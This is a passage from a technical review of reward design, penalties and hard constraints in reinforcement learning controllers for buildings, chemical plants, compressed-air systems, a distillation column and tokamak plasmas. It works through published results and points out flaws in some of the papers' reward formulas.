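where c is the comfort loss, e is the energy cost and g is carbon emissions. Comfort loss measures lost productivity, weighted by how many people are in each zone. It grows in proportion to the deviation from the comfort band up to 5 K and faster beyond that. The simulator enforces minimum ventilation, so a policy can't save energy by shutting off the air.

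Chen and colleagues first used MPC. Their controller predicts each zone's next temperature from the airflow, the temperature of the supplied air and the heat from a hot-water coil. One version finds the cheapest action that keeps every zone within its band. If that is impossible, it minimizes the violation first and the cost second. The other version minimizes

cost + w × (total degrees outside the bands).

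Everything else is the same. They compared the two on the 30 training scenarios, which combine six buildings with five climates, and on 48 other buildings from the competition's generator. The table gives the average loss per step, multiplied by 1,000. The total includes the comfort part, and the rest is energy and carbon.

| Treatment of comfort | Training: total | Training: comfort part | Unseen: total | Unseen: comfort part |
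|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 | 0.16 | 11.06 | 0.59 |
| Penalty, w = 100,000 | 8.50 | 0.16 | 11.06 | 0.59 |
| Penalty, w = 10,000 | 8.48 | 0.16 | 11.49 | 1.10 |
| Penalty, w = 3,000 | 9.14 | 1.04 | 52.97 | 44.75 |
| Penalty, w = 1,000 | 142.2 | 137.5 | 630.9 | 629.0 |

At the highest weight, the penalty has the same effect as the hard limit, as the theorem predicts. At a weight of 3,000, the controller reduces the energy and carbon part by 3% on the training buildings but loses six times as much comfort. At 1,000, it practically stops maintaining comfort.

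The numbers also give an estimate of the shadow price in the competition's own units. Reducing w from 10,000 to 3,000 on the training buildings lowers the energy and carbon part of the score by 0.22 and raises the comfort part by 0.88. The comfort part is 0.6 times the comfort loss, so the loss rises by 0.88/0.6 = 1.47. Each additional unit of comfort loss therefore lowers the energy and carbon part by 0.22/1.47, or about 0.15. The score's penalty for that unit is 0.6, about four times as much, so meeting the comfort requirement is clearly worthwhile.

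A designer who tuned w on the training buildings would choose 10,000, which beats the hard limit there by 0.2%. On the 48 unseen buildings, the same weight does 3.9% worse than the hard limit. The gap is 11.6% in Phoenix and 4.9% in Minneapolis, but zero in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. On the competition's hidden test buildings, the two scored almost the same.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to a higher shadow price in the unseen buildings. Their table doesn't fully support this. Between the same two weights, the calculation above gives only about 0.03 for the unseen buildings, partly because comfort had already collapsed in many of them and large deviations count extra. The weight w also uses a different unit, since it applies to degrees of predicted deviation at the next step, regardless of how many people are in the zone. The necessary w clearly varies between buildings, but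 it is less clear that comfort has a higher shadow price in the new ones.

On the training buildings, a penalty weight of 100,000 performed only 0.2% worse than 10,000, and on the unseen buildings it still performed as well as the hard limit. With a solver, setting the penalty far above the estimated shadow price is therefore a safe choice that sacrifices little performance.

### Three ways to teach the same requirement

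In the other half of the study, a neural network trained with PPO chooses the airflow and reheat for each zone, while the central air units keep the same optimizer. All versions of the policy receive the same information from the zone model but differ in how training treats comfort.

The fixed-penalty method uses the competition's own reward, which gives comfort a weight of 0.6. The Lagrangian method multiplies the comfort part by λ, which starts at 1. After each round of training, λ rises by 20 times the amount by which the average comfort part exceeds 0.0003. For example, an average of 0.0103 raises λ by 0.2.

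The projection replaces any action predicted to take a zone out of the comfort band with the nearest action predicted to keep it inside. Suppose a cold zone needs airflow and reheat settings that add up to at least 0.6. If the policy chooses 0.3 and 0.1, the nearest permitted pair is 0.4 and 0.2. If no permitted pair exists, the program applies the policy's action unchanged.

The table shows the average loss per step on four held-out scenarios, again multiplied by 1,000, with the comfort part in brackets.

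| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

The projection kept comfort losses tiny from the start, so the policy could use its early training to learn to save energy. The Lagrangian method later overtook it and reached the lowest loss. With the fixed penalty, the policy never learned to meet the comfort requirement, and its comfort loss after 3 million steps was about as high as at the beginning.

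These averages come from only three runs per treatment up to 400,000 steps and two separate runs per treatment beyond that. Each test covered only seven days. At 400,000 steps, the treatments' scores overlapped, so the ranking there means little. The difference is clearer at 3 million steps, where the Lagrangian runs scored 21 and 35 and the projection runs scored 58 and 56, but there are still only two runs per treatment.

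The fixed penalty failed even though its weight of 0.6 was about four times the estimated shadow price. Without the comfort part, the fixed-penalty policy's total was 25.9 for energy and carbon, compared with 26.4 for the Lagrangian policy. It therefore gave up a great deal of comfort and saved almost nothing, which was a failure of learning.

Chen and colleagues conjecture that the learning signal was too weak. All zones share a single reward at each step, so one cold zone barely changes it. The multiplier amplifies that signal, and it had reached 19 to 30 after 400,000 steps. If the conjecture is right, a fixed comfort weight about 20 times larger might have worked as well. They didn't test one, so it's unclear whether the benefit came from adjusting the weight or simply from making it larger.

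The multiplier also didn't settle at the shadow price, although in theory it would. By the MPC estimate, a λ of about 0.15/0.6 = 0.25 would be enough for a perfect optimizer. In the two long runs, λ reached 61 and 50 and was still rising, because training rounds met the limit only when the simulated building was almost empty. A multiplier of that size mostly reflects how hard the requirement was to learn, so it isn't a good estimate of the shadow price of comfort.

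### Why the projected policy may have got worse

After about 1.3 million steps, the projected policies began to use more energy, although comfort stayed excellent. The increase occurred in both runs, during training as well as testing, so the held-out scenarios didn't cause it. Random exploration is an unlikely cause because it decreased throughout.

Chen and colleagues haven't identified the cause. One possible cause is that PPO credits the result to the action the policy chose, although the building received the projected one. In the example with the cold zone, a choice of 0.2 and 0 also becomes 0.4 and 0.2, so it earns the same reward as 0.3 and 0.1. The policy therefore can't learn from the reward that 0.3 and 0.1 was closer to a permitted action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing and identifies it as a key limitation of the method.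 Action aliasing fits the conjecture, but it doesn't explain why the policies first improved for more than a million steps. One way to test this explanation would be to add a small penalty for the distance between the chosen and the projected action.

MPC still did much better than all three learned policies on the hidden test buildings, with a loss of about 0.012, compared with 0.035 for the Lagrangian policy, 0.050 for the projection and 0.059 for the fixed penalty. These scores come from one policy per treatment, trained for 1.2 million steps, so longer training might narrow the gap.

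### When a penalty is the better choice

A hard limit is wasteful if meeting the requirement costs more than it is worth. Chen and colleagues showed this by rescoring their MPC runs with lower comfort weights. At a weight of 0.2, the hard limit was still as good as the best penalty. At 0.06, below the estimated shadow price of 0.15, the penalty with w = 3,000 scored 1.8% better than the hard limit. At 0.006, the penalty with w = 1,000 scored 28% better, because at that weight a controller scores well by nearly abandoning comfort. A landlord would rarely value comfort that little, but the same reasoning applies to an unoccupied storeroom.

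A penalty is also the only option when no model links actions to outcomes. The projection worked because a simple formula predicts a zone's temperature five minutes ahead, and the filter in the cooling trials also depended on its predictions. A robot that can't predict which grasp will slip has to rely on a penalty.

When a limit can't always be met, making it a hard limit requires a fallback rule. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, November 2026) examines this case in a simulated house with a heat pump and no cooling. Some violations are unavoidable because an episode can start outside the comfort band and sunshine can overheat the house. The penalty weight w again multiplies the degrees outside the band, but its scale differs from the one Chen and colleagues use. The table compares MPC with SAC, an RL algorithm. One kelvin-hour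 is one hour spent one degree outside the band.

| Controller | Energy, kWh per m² | Violation, kelvin-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, w = 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| MPC, hard limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, w = 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, w = 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 2.81 | 7.5 |

In MPC, the hard limit is really a penalty with a weight of 1,000, and it used 6.8% more energy than a weight of 2. In RL, raising the weight from 2 to only 100 increased SAC's energy use by 47%, and SAC then used far more energy than MPC did at a similar level of comfort. A large weight that protects comfort with little extra energy in MPC can therefore require much more in RL, perhaps because the comfort term is so large that differences in energy use barely affect the reward.

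The Lagrangian version had a tolerance of zero, so every estimate of the violation was above the limit and the multiplier could only rise. It reached its cap of 100 in all ten training runs, five with SAC and five with another algorithm. The cap then acted as the penalty weight that the designer had avoided choosing. Liebeskind and colleagues point out that a small allowance, such as a fixed number of kelvin-hours, would let the multiplier settle. But the designer would then have to decide how much discomfort to allow.

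## Chemical reactors, distillation columns and compressed air

A temperature one degree out of range can spoil hours of product in a chemical plant, whereas in a building it leads to complaints. In some reactors, a larger deviation starts a reaction that the cooling system can no longer stop.

### What a process controller is rewarded for

Most controllers in a process plant hold a measured quantity, such as a temperature, level or pressure, near a set value. Bloor and colleagues describe the usual objective as a sum of penalties over time for distance from the set value or for energy use. Batch processes make one load of product at a time, so the objective depends on the quality and yield at the end of the batch.

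Failures vary widely in severity. Off-specification product misses a quality limit, so the plant has to rework it, sell it cheaply or throw it away. A trip is an automatic shutdown that stops production until operators restart the plant. In a runaway, the heat of a reaction speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat, until the cooling can't keep up.

The penalty for a trip is fairly easy to set. If a plant earns €5,000 an hour and a trip stops it for 12 hours, the trip loses €60,000. Running closer to a limit to earn an extra €50 an hour is then worthwhile only if it causes less than one extra trip in 1,200 hours. A similar calculation for an explosion would need a price for injuries and deaths, and explosions are so rare that a policy would almost never encounter one in training. Plants therefore use separate equipment to prevent them.

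### Interlocks and relief valves

An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks or forces an action under certain conditions. For example, it may close a feed valve when a reactor gets too hot. Many plants also have relief valves, which open when the pressure overcomes a spring, and a separate emergency shutdown system with its own sensors. None of these protections depends on the learned policy, so they still work if the policy is badly trained or its computer has crashed.

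A penalty can't replace such equipment, because it acts only during training. It influences the policy only in situations that the simulator or log contained, and only as accurately as the simulator predicts a runaway. A large enough gain in yield can also outweigh the penalty for a small risk. A constrained Markov decision process doesn't solve this, because it usually limits the penalized quantity only on average over runs.

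The reward still matters in a plant with interlocks, because interlocks can fail. Suppose an interlock fails 1 in every 100 times it is needed. If the old controller needed it once every ten years, the plant can expect one unprotected event in 1,000 years. A new controller that needs it every month shortens that to about eight years. A simulator can encourage this behavior if its interlock returns the plant to normal without any downtime, because a policy could then rely on the interlock without losing production.

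### A reactor with a penalty of 1,000

*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) simulates a reactor in which a chemical called an initiator makes small molecules link into a polymer. Every half hour for 100 hours, the controller adjusts the initiator feed and the coolant temperature. In the start-up task, it must raise the polymer concentration from 0 to 100 kg/m³ at 350 K. In the other two tasks, it switches between this product and one made at 90 kg/m³ and 355 K. The reaction runs away at about 365 K, depending on the concentrations.

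The reward at step t is

rₜ = −1000 if e_T < −50,
rₜ = (Eₜ₋₁ − Eₜ) + bₜ otherwise.

Here e_T is the temperature error in kelvins, and E is the sum of the absolute values of e_T and the concentration error in kg/m³. The bonus b starts when the reactor is within 2 kg/m³ and 1 K of the target and rises to 10 at the target itself. It depends only on whichever error is larger relative to its threshold, so a reactor that is 0.5 K and 0.4 kg/m³ off target gets a bonus of 5.

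The first line of the formula applies a penalty when the temperature error, not the temperature itself, is below −50. The paper describes this as a temperature below −50 °C, "representing a thermal runaway condition", which can't be right because a runaway is hot and −50 °C is far colder than the coolant ever gets. The penalty makes sense if the error is the set value minus the measured temperature, so that −50 means 50 K too hot, or 400 K for a set value of 350 K. The paper doesn't define the sign. With the opposite convention, the penalty would apply to a cold reactor but not to a runaway.

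Even under the sensible reading, the 400 K limit is 35 K above the temperature at which the reaction runs away. A runaway would probably exceed the limit, so the penalty would still apply, but later. But a policy that lets the reactor reach 364 K and then recovers receives no extra penalty for the near miss.

The penalty is large compared with the reward from a normal run. The error reductions add up to the initial error minus the final error, which is at most 100 in the start-up task and 15 in the others. A reactor exactly on target for all 200 steps would receive 2,000 in bonuses, so one penalty cancels 50 hours of perfect operation.

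Discounting reduces the value of future bonuses, which makes an immediate runaway look even worse by comparison. Durkin and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, at which a bonus of 10 at every future step is worth only 100. A more aggressive action that put the reactor on target at once instead of two steps later would gain about 19, so it would be worth taking only if the risk of an immediate runaway were below about 2%.

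A delayed runaway counts for much less. Liquid stays in this reactor for 5.6 hours on average, so a mistake with the initiator may take hours to have its full effect. A penalty of 1,000 is discounted to 349 if it comes five hours after the mistake, and to about 6 if it comes a day after, which is less than the bonus for a single step on target.

The error-reduction term looks like potential-based shaping with −E as the potential, but it leaves out the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, it splits into two parts:

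Eₜ₋₁ − Eₜ = (Eₜ₋₁ − 0.9Eₜ) − 0.1Eₜ.

The part in brackets is true potential-based shaping and doesn't affect which policy is best. The rest is a penalty of 0.1 per step for each unit of remaining error. The reward therefore penalizes the error itself, although the paper presents it as a reward for improvement. It also gives an error of 1 K the same weight as an error of 1 kg/m³, which is a result of the choice of units.

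### A penalty that is missing from the log

Durkin and colleagues trained their policies only on logged data. They created the logs by running each task 100 times with PI controllers, which are PID controllers that ignore the error's rate of change. They drew the controllers' settings at random from a tenfold range, so some reacted slowly and others aggressively.

They then trained a policy with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an algorithm that estimates the value of an action only if the log contains it. This avoids unreliable guesses about untried actions, but it also means that a penalty can affect the policy only if it occurs in the log. In the switch from 355 to 350 K, the temperature settled near its target in all 100 logged runs, so the penalty never occurred, and raising it from 1 to 1 million would not have changed the policy. If the trained policy avoids runaways in this task, it does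 so because the logged controllers avoided them.

In the other two tasks, aggressive PI settings could cause a runaway. The paper doesn't report how many of the logged runs had one, so it is unclear how much the penalty influenced those policies.

### Correcting each action in operation

To make the policies safer, Durkin and colleagues added a correction that works while the policy is running:

1. The policy proposes a change in the initiator feed and the coolant temperature.
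2. A second neural network, trained on the same logs, predicts the total error E for the current state and the proposed action. Its structure makes the predicted error convex in the action, which means that it forms a single bowl without separate dips.
3. The program calculates the slope of this bowl at the proposed action and moves the action a short distance downhill.
4. It brings the result back into the permitted range if necessary and applies it.

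Suppose the policy proposes to raise the coolant temperature by 1 K, and the predicted error grows by 0.8 for each additional kelvin. With a step size of 0.5, the program subtracts 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from the proposed increase and raises the temperature by 0.6 K.

Durkin and colleagues call this a safety layer, but the second network predicts only the distance from the target. Its prediction is therefore the same for a reactor 10 K too hot as for one 10 K too cold, although only the hot one is close to a runaway. The correction also enforces no limit, unlike the projection in the building study. They mention that the predicted quantity could include violations of limits, which seems necessary for this reactor.

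The convex network predicted errors less accurately than an ordinary network, missing by 2.20 on average compared with 0.47, but its corrections worked better. The two networks often gave opposite corrections for the coolant temperature. Durkin and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network relied mostly on the reactor's state and little on the action. The engineers in the cooling trials with Trane had to guard against the same problem.

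The table shows the average reward on each task, rescaled so that the worst logged PI run scores 0 and the best scores 100. The imitation policy copies the logged actions and does not use the reward.

| Task | Logged PI controllers | Imitation | Imitation with correction | IQL | IQL with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 39.4 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 98.6 | 96.7 |
| Switch to 355 K | 52.6 | 72.6 | 80.8 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
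| Switch to 350 K | 41.4 | 4.7 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| Average | 44.5 | 39.5 | 71.3 | 92.0 | 92.3 |

The correction greatly improved the imitation policy but made almost no difference to IQL's average score. It may still help IQL in bad runs, since in the start-up task it raised the lowest score from 72.7 to 81.1 while slightly lowering the average. With the correction, the imitation policy moved toward the target faster but overshot somewhat, and Durkin and colleagues had to tune the step size to limit the overshoot.

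They conclude that RL trained on logs can outperform traditional control. It clearly beat the average PI controller, but the PI settings were random. The best PI run in each task defined a score of 100, and IQL averaged less than that. That run's score is partly luck, since it was the best of 100 noisy runs, but an engineer would also tune a PI controller before comparing it with anything. The study was done entirely in simulation and doesn't report how often each controller caused a runaway.

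### Compressed air and the missing lower limit

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) studies the compressed-air supply of a tool factory. Three 30 kW compressors fill about 5 m³ of tanks and pipes. Two can vary their speed, and the third is either on or off. Tools and machines stop working properly if the pressure is too low, and the compressors waste energy if it is higher than necessary. The technical upper limit is 8 bar.

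The reward at each five-second step is

R = −(C_energy + P_pressure + P_switching).

C_energy is the price of the electricity used. P_switching applies when the on-off compressor exceeds its hourly switching allowance, which refills a little at every step. The pressure penalty is

P_pressure = α · max(0, p/p_ref − 1),

where p is the pressure in the tank, p_ref is the reference pressure and α is a weight. Suppose the reference is 8 bar and electricity costs €0.20 per kWh. Running one compressor at full power for a step then costs 0.83 cents, and a pressure of 8.1 bar gives a penalty of 0.0125α. The two are equal at α = 0.67, if the penalty is also in euros. The paper doesn't publish the actual weight.

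The paper describes this term as a penalty for deviations from the reference pressure, but the formula penalizes only pressure above it. The best policy under the published formula would therefore be to leave every compressor off. This would earn the highest possible reward, 0, at each step, even though the factory would run out of compressed air.

The trained policy instead raises compressor output when the pressure falls. Bezold and colleagues suggest that it learned the pressure limits by interacting with the simulator, but the published reward gives it no reason to respect a lower limit. Ending the run at low pressure would not give it one either, since a finished run uses no more electricity. Most likely, the program penalized deviations in both directions or had a separate penalty for low pressure, and the paper doesn't mention this.

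The switching penalty depends on the remaining switching allowance, but the inputs described in the paper are only the pressure, the forecast demand and the current compressor levels. The network's memory component could track past switches, but adding the allowance as an input would be simpler. With a discount factor of 0.995, a penalty half an hour away also counts for only 16% of an immediate one, which makes the policy somewhat short-sighted about an hourly limit.

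Bezold and colleagues chose the weights of the pressure and switching penalties by trying different values in preliminary experiments. They report that moderate changes to the weights shifted the balance between energy use, pressure and switching but didn't change the general strategy. They don't give the weights or the results for each, so readers can't tell how large a "moderate" change is.

In a simulation of one representative day, based on the factory's recorded demand, the policy used about 4% less energy than the installed controller. It kept the pressure below 8 bar and lower on average than the controller did. One day is too short to establish a yearly saving. The simulator gave the policy the actual demand up to 25 seconds ahead, depending on the version, whereas a real factory would have to predict it.

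### What the explanation methods revealed

Bezold and colleagues devote most of the compressed-air paper to finding out what the policy had learned, using three methods that answer slightly different questions.

They first fixed the pressure and gradually raised the forecast demand. With one compressor, the output rose smoothly. With three, it rose in steps as the policy brought in more machines, much as an ordinary compressor controller would. But they ran this test at 7.9 to 8.3 bar, so it covers pressures above the limit and gives little evidence about low pressure.

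They then generated 800 random situations and measured how much a tiny change in each input changed the output. The pressure had the most influence in every version, followed by the demand forecast for the next five seconds. Forecasts further ahead mattered less.

The last method, SHAP, takes the difference between the policy's output in a particular situation and its average output, and divides that difference among the inputs. The pressure input raised output strongly at the lowest permitted pressure and reduced it at the highest. High forecast demand also raised output. These results are the best evidence that something in training discouraged low pressure, because the published formula alone gives no incentive for this behavior.

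The rankings are less informative on their own. After only five rounds of training, SHAP ranked the level of one compressor as the most important input, which Bezold and colleagues regard as a sign of an untrained policy. After full training in the same setup, that level still ranked above the demand forecast. The methods can show that a policy ignores the pressure, but they don't measure how often a sudden rise in demand would leave the factory short of air.

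### Rewarding a substitute for yield

The controller of a continuous process like the air supply receives useful feedback at every step, but in a batch process the result that matters may arrive only at the end. *SMPL* (2022), a collection of simulated production processes, includes a penicillin fermentation in which the goal is to produce as much as possible per batch while avoiding extreme inputs, outputs and changes that could break the reactor.

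Suppose such a batch takes 1,000 steps and the controller receives the yield as a reward at the end. At γ = 0.99, that reward is discounted to about 0.004% of its value at the first step, so the early feeding decisions hardly affect the return. The algorithm also has to work out which of the 1,000 decisions made the batch good or bad.

A designer can instead reward each increase in penicillin concentration. The controller then learns within a few steps whether a change in feeding helped. Because training is always limited, a controller trained this way can reach a higher yield than one rewarded for yield itself.

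The substitute is safe only if it ranks policies in nearly the same order as the yield. Concentration doesn't always, because the amount of product also depends on the volume. A tank with 100 m³ of broth at 30 kg/m³ contains 3,000 kg of penicillin, and one with 90 m³ at 32 kg/m³ contains 2,880 kg, but a reward based on concentration is higher for the second. A controller could exploit this by adding less feed to keep the broth concentrated. Discounting can also favor a culture that produces quickly at first over one that would produce more later.

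Rewarding each increase in the total mass of penicillin would remove the problem with volume. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final mass minus the initial mass, so they rank batches exactly as the yield does. The final comparison between controllers should use the yield, whichever substitute the designer uses in training.

### A distillation column under RL control

The longest-running industrial example is a distillation column that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR and is now part of ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, developed the RL algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

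The column has to separate substances with similar boiling points. The controller must keep the liquid at a suitable level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible, so the plant needs less steam. Rain or snow can disturb the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. The existing automatic controls could not handle these disturbances, and operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with support from Yokogawa.

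The engineers trained the policy in a simulator of the plant and checked its decisions against past operating data. For six months, it only made recommendations. Operators reviewed these and manually entered the ones they accepted. If the policy's behavior was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, the engineers went back to training it.

The policy controlled the column directly for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the column made only products that met the specification and that operators had to do little more than monitor it. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited the policy's actions, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off and return to conventional control.

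ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after nearly a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) reported stable operation while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C over the year, and the same policy remained usable after maintenance changed parts of the plant. The controller used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control did, but this figure does not cover the energy use of the whole plant.

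By 2026, the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems, according to Sakura. This is much stronger evidence of reliability than a simulation or a three-month trial, but it is weaker evidence that RL was the best method, because the controller was compared with manual operation and all the figures come from the supplier and its customer. A newly designed MPC system might also have saved steam, but the companies have not published a comparison with one.

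Yokogawa has since extended the method to other sites. In October 2025, it announced that several of its autonomous control agents had gone into service at a large Aramco gas facility. On November 19, 2026, it began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions built in as standard, as it announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news summary, adds that the trained policy runs inside the standard field controller. Operators can monitor it from their usual screens, as they would a PID loop.

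The reward function is still largely unknown. Takamitsu Matsubara, who helped develop the algorithm, called reward design the key to RL and stressed the importance of building in knowledge of process control. The announcements of the trial and the adoption list the goals as product quality, a suitable liquid level and maximum use of waste heat, but give no formula or weights. They also don't say whether off-specification product earned a fixed penalty, or whether the operators' judgments influenced the reward or only the decision to use the policy. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the controller's good record is due to its reward and how much to the fixed limits around it.

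## Keeping a fusion plasma stable

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to keep a plasma away from its walls. A plasma is a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. Coils around the vessel and an electric current in the plasma create the fields. Researchers hope to produce power by fusing hydrogen nuclei in the plasma, but today's tokamaks are research machines, and a run, or shot, often lasts only seconds. In a disruption, the plasma suddenly loses its heat and current, which ends the shot. According to *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), even a few disruptions could permanently damage the inner surfaces of ITER, a very large tokamak under construction in France. Tokamaks are therefore a good test of reward design for systems where one failure ends the run.

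### Nineteen coils and one reward

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes controllers that Google DeepMind and the Swiss university EPFL developed for TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The policy takes 92 magnetic and electrical measurements as input and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. It must meet several targets at once, including the plasma's current, position and shape. Tall, narrow plasmas hold heat better, but any small vertical drift grows within milliseconds unless the coils correct it.

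The reward function turns each error into a score between 0 and 1 and combines the scores into one number. Perfect control for one second earns a reward of 100. If the policy breaks an operating limit or enters a state that the simulator represents poorly, the episode ends with a large negative reward.

That negative reward probably matters a great deal. A perfect step earns only 0.01, so at the study's discount factor of 0.99, perfect control forever earns a total discounted reward of 1. Without the negative reward, a policy that lost the plasma would forgo at most 1. The termination trap doesn't arise, because the scores for each step are never negative.

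In a test on TCV with changing targets, the controller's typical error was 0.62 kA in the plasma current, which reached 150 kA, and 0.75 cm in the plasma's boundary. Both were within the aims of 5 kA and 2 cm. Another controller held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. When the reward covered only position and current, the policy produced a rounder plasma, which removes the vertical instability. That was a sensible solution, but an experimenter who wanted a tall plasma would have had to include its shape in the reward.

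Degrave and colleagues warn that training does not guarantee that a controller will avoid disruptions. They advise adding a simpler fallback controller or an interlock to any machine that can't tolerate disruptions.

### Turning an error into a score

In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) tried to make the TCV controllers more accurate by adjusting the reward function. They call this reward shaping, using the term for adjustments to the reward function in general rather than for potential-based shaping.

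For each quantity, the designer chooses a "good" error, which scores 1, and a "bad" error, which scores 0.1. An error of d then scores

φ(d) = 2 / (1 + 19^((d − good)/(bad − good))),

and anything better than "good" also scores 1. The original limits were 0.5 and 5 cm, if the published values are in meters. Tracey and colleagues compared them with tighter limits of 0 and 2.5 cm.

| Error | Score with original limits | Score with tighter limits |
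|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 10 cm | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

With the original limits, a policy gains nothing by reducing an error below 0.5 cm. The tighter limits reward that reduction but give very little guidance far from the target. Reducing the error from 10 cm to 9 cm raises the original score by 0.004 and the tighter one by 0.00003, about a hundredth as much.

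### Letting the worst score dominate

A plain average of the scores would let a policy make up for a badly placed plasma with a very accurate current. That is a poor trade in a tokamak, because a plasma with the right current can still hit the wall. Tracey and colleagues combine the scores with a function called SmoothMax:

S = Σ wᵢxᵢe^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αxᵢ).

Here xᵢ are the scores, wᵢ are weights, and α sets how much the low scores dominate. At α = 0, S is an ordinary weighted average. As α becomes more negative, S approaches the lowest score, so the function acts as a smooth minimum here.

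Suppose three equally weighted scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and α is −5. The factor e^(αx) is 0.011 for each of the high scores and 0.368 for the low one, so the low score gets 94% of the total weight. S is about 0.24, while the plain average is 0.67. Raising the low score from 0.2 to 0.3 increases S by 0.11 but the average by only 0.03.

At α = −5, the formula oddly lowers the reward when a score that is already more than 0.2 above S improves. For example, if both high scores fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and the worst stays at 0.2, S rises from 0.24 to 0.29, because the two reduced scores get more weight and are still better than the worst one.

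This doesn't change the best policy if the controller can meet every target, since S reaches its maximum of 1 only when every score is 1. But it could mislead training while one target remains out of reach. The geometric mean, which Degrave and colleagues also used to combine scores, avoids the problem because it never falls when a score improves. It also gives a higher combined score, 0.55, for the same three scores.

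### What tighter limits changed

On the simple task of holding a plasma in its starting shape, the tighter limits reduced the average boundary error in simulation from 0.57 to 0.20 cm without increasing the error in the plasma current. Tightening the limits gradually during training brought no clear benefit, with an error of 0.49 cm. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the algorithm's estimates of future reward didn't adjust quickly enough to the changing reward. In the waste-sorting curriculum, training kept the policy fixed for a while to give these estimates time to adjust.

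The "snowflake", a configuration with two X-points close together, was a harder task. An X-point is where the plasma's boundary crosses itself, and it helps direct the exhaust to a chosen part of the wall. The table gives averages over five simulated training runs. Only the limits for the X-point changed.

| Training | Current error | Boundary error | X-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original limits | 0.85% | 1.12 cm | 0.67 cm |
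| Original limits, second phase with the same limits | 0.50% | 0.72 cm | 0.54 cm |
| Original limits, second phase with tighter limits | 0.72% | 0.85 cm | 0.29 cm |
| Tighter limits from the start | 6.14% | 4.54 cm | 1.20 cm |

The fairest comparison is between the two policies that trained for a second phase. Tighter limits cut the X-point error by almost half, but the current error was 43% larger and the boundary error 17% larger. Those two increases could be due to chance.

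Training usually failed when the limits were tighter from the start, because the policy rarely brought the second X-point to the right place. A misplaced X-point scores almost zero, and SmoothMax then keeps progress on the other targets from showing in the combined reward. The side effect described above may have made this worse by lowering the reward for some of that progress.

Results on the real machine were mixed. For the simple plasma, tighter limits cut the boundary error in simulation from 0.35 to 0.18 cm in a comparison of individual controllers. On TCV, the controller with tighter limits had the larger error, 0.86 cm versus 0.70 cm. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more specialized controller performed worse there. This is hard to confirm with one shot each. But reducing the simulated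 error further has little value when errors on the machine are already two to five times as large.

For the snowflake, the X-point error on TCV fell to 1.74 cm, from 3.66 cm in the 2022 experiment, while the boundary error rose by 8%. But the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the controller took over. Its vertical oscillations had grown, and the boundary kept switching between the two X-points. The published errors cover only the time before control was lost, so they overstate how well the shot went. One shot isn't enough to show that the tighter limits caused the disruption, but the X-point score measures only distance from a target, so a plasma can score well even when it is close to instability.

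### The same idea on a larger machine

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), mostly from the company Next Step Fusion, used a similar reward for DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. Their reward scores the boundary, the center of the plasma and the X-point separately, each with a good error of 0 cm and a bad error of 8 cm. It combines the three scores using a smooth maximum with α = −5.

Training episodes end when the plasma is more than 16 cm from its target. A plasma at that distance scores only 0.006, so ending the episode removes little reward unless the policy could have recovered. The main benefit is probably that less simulation time is used on plasmas that are unlikely to recover.

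In 11 shots, the better-performing type of controller usually kept the average boundary error below about 1.2 cm and the center within 0.7 cm of its target. The X-point was typically off by 0.4 cm horizontally but 4 cm vertically. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the vertical error to the simulator, because the X-point's height depends on currents near the plasma's edge that training did not control. A reward that emphasizes the worst error can only balance the errors as the simulator calculates them.

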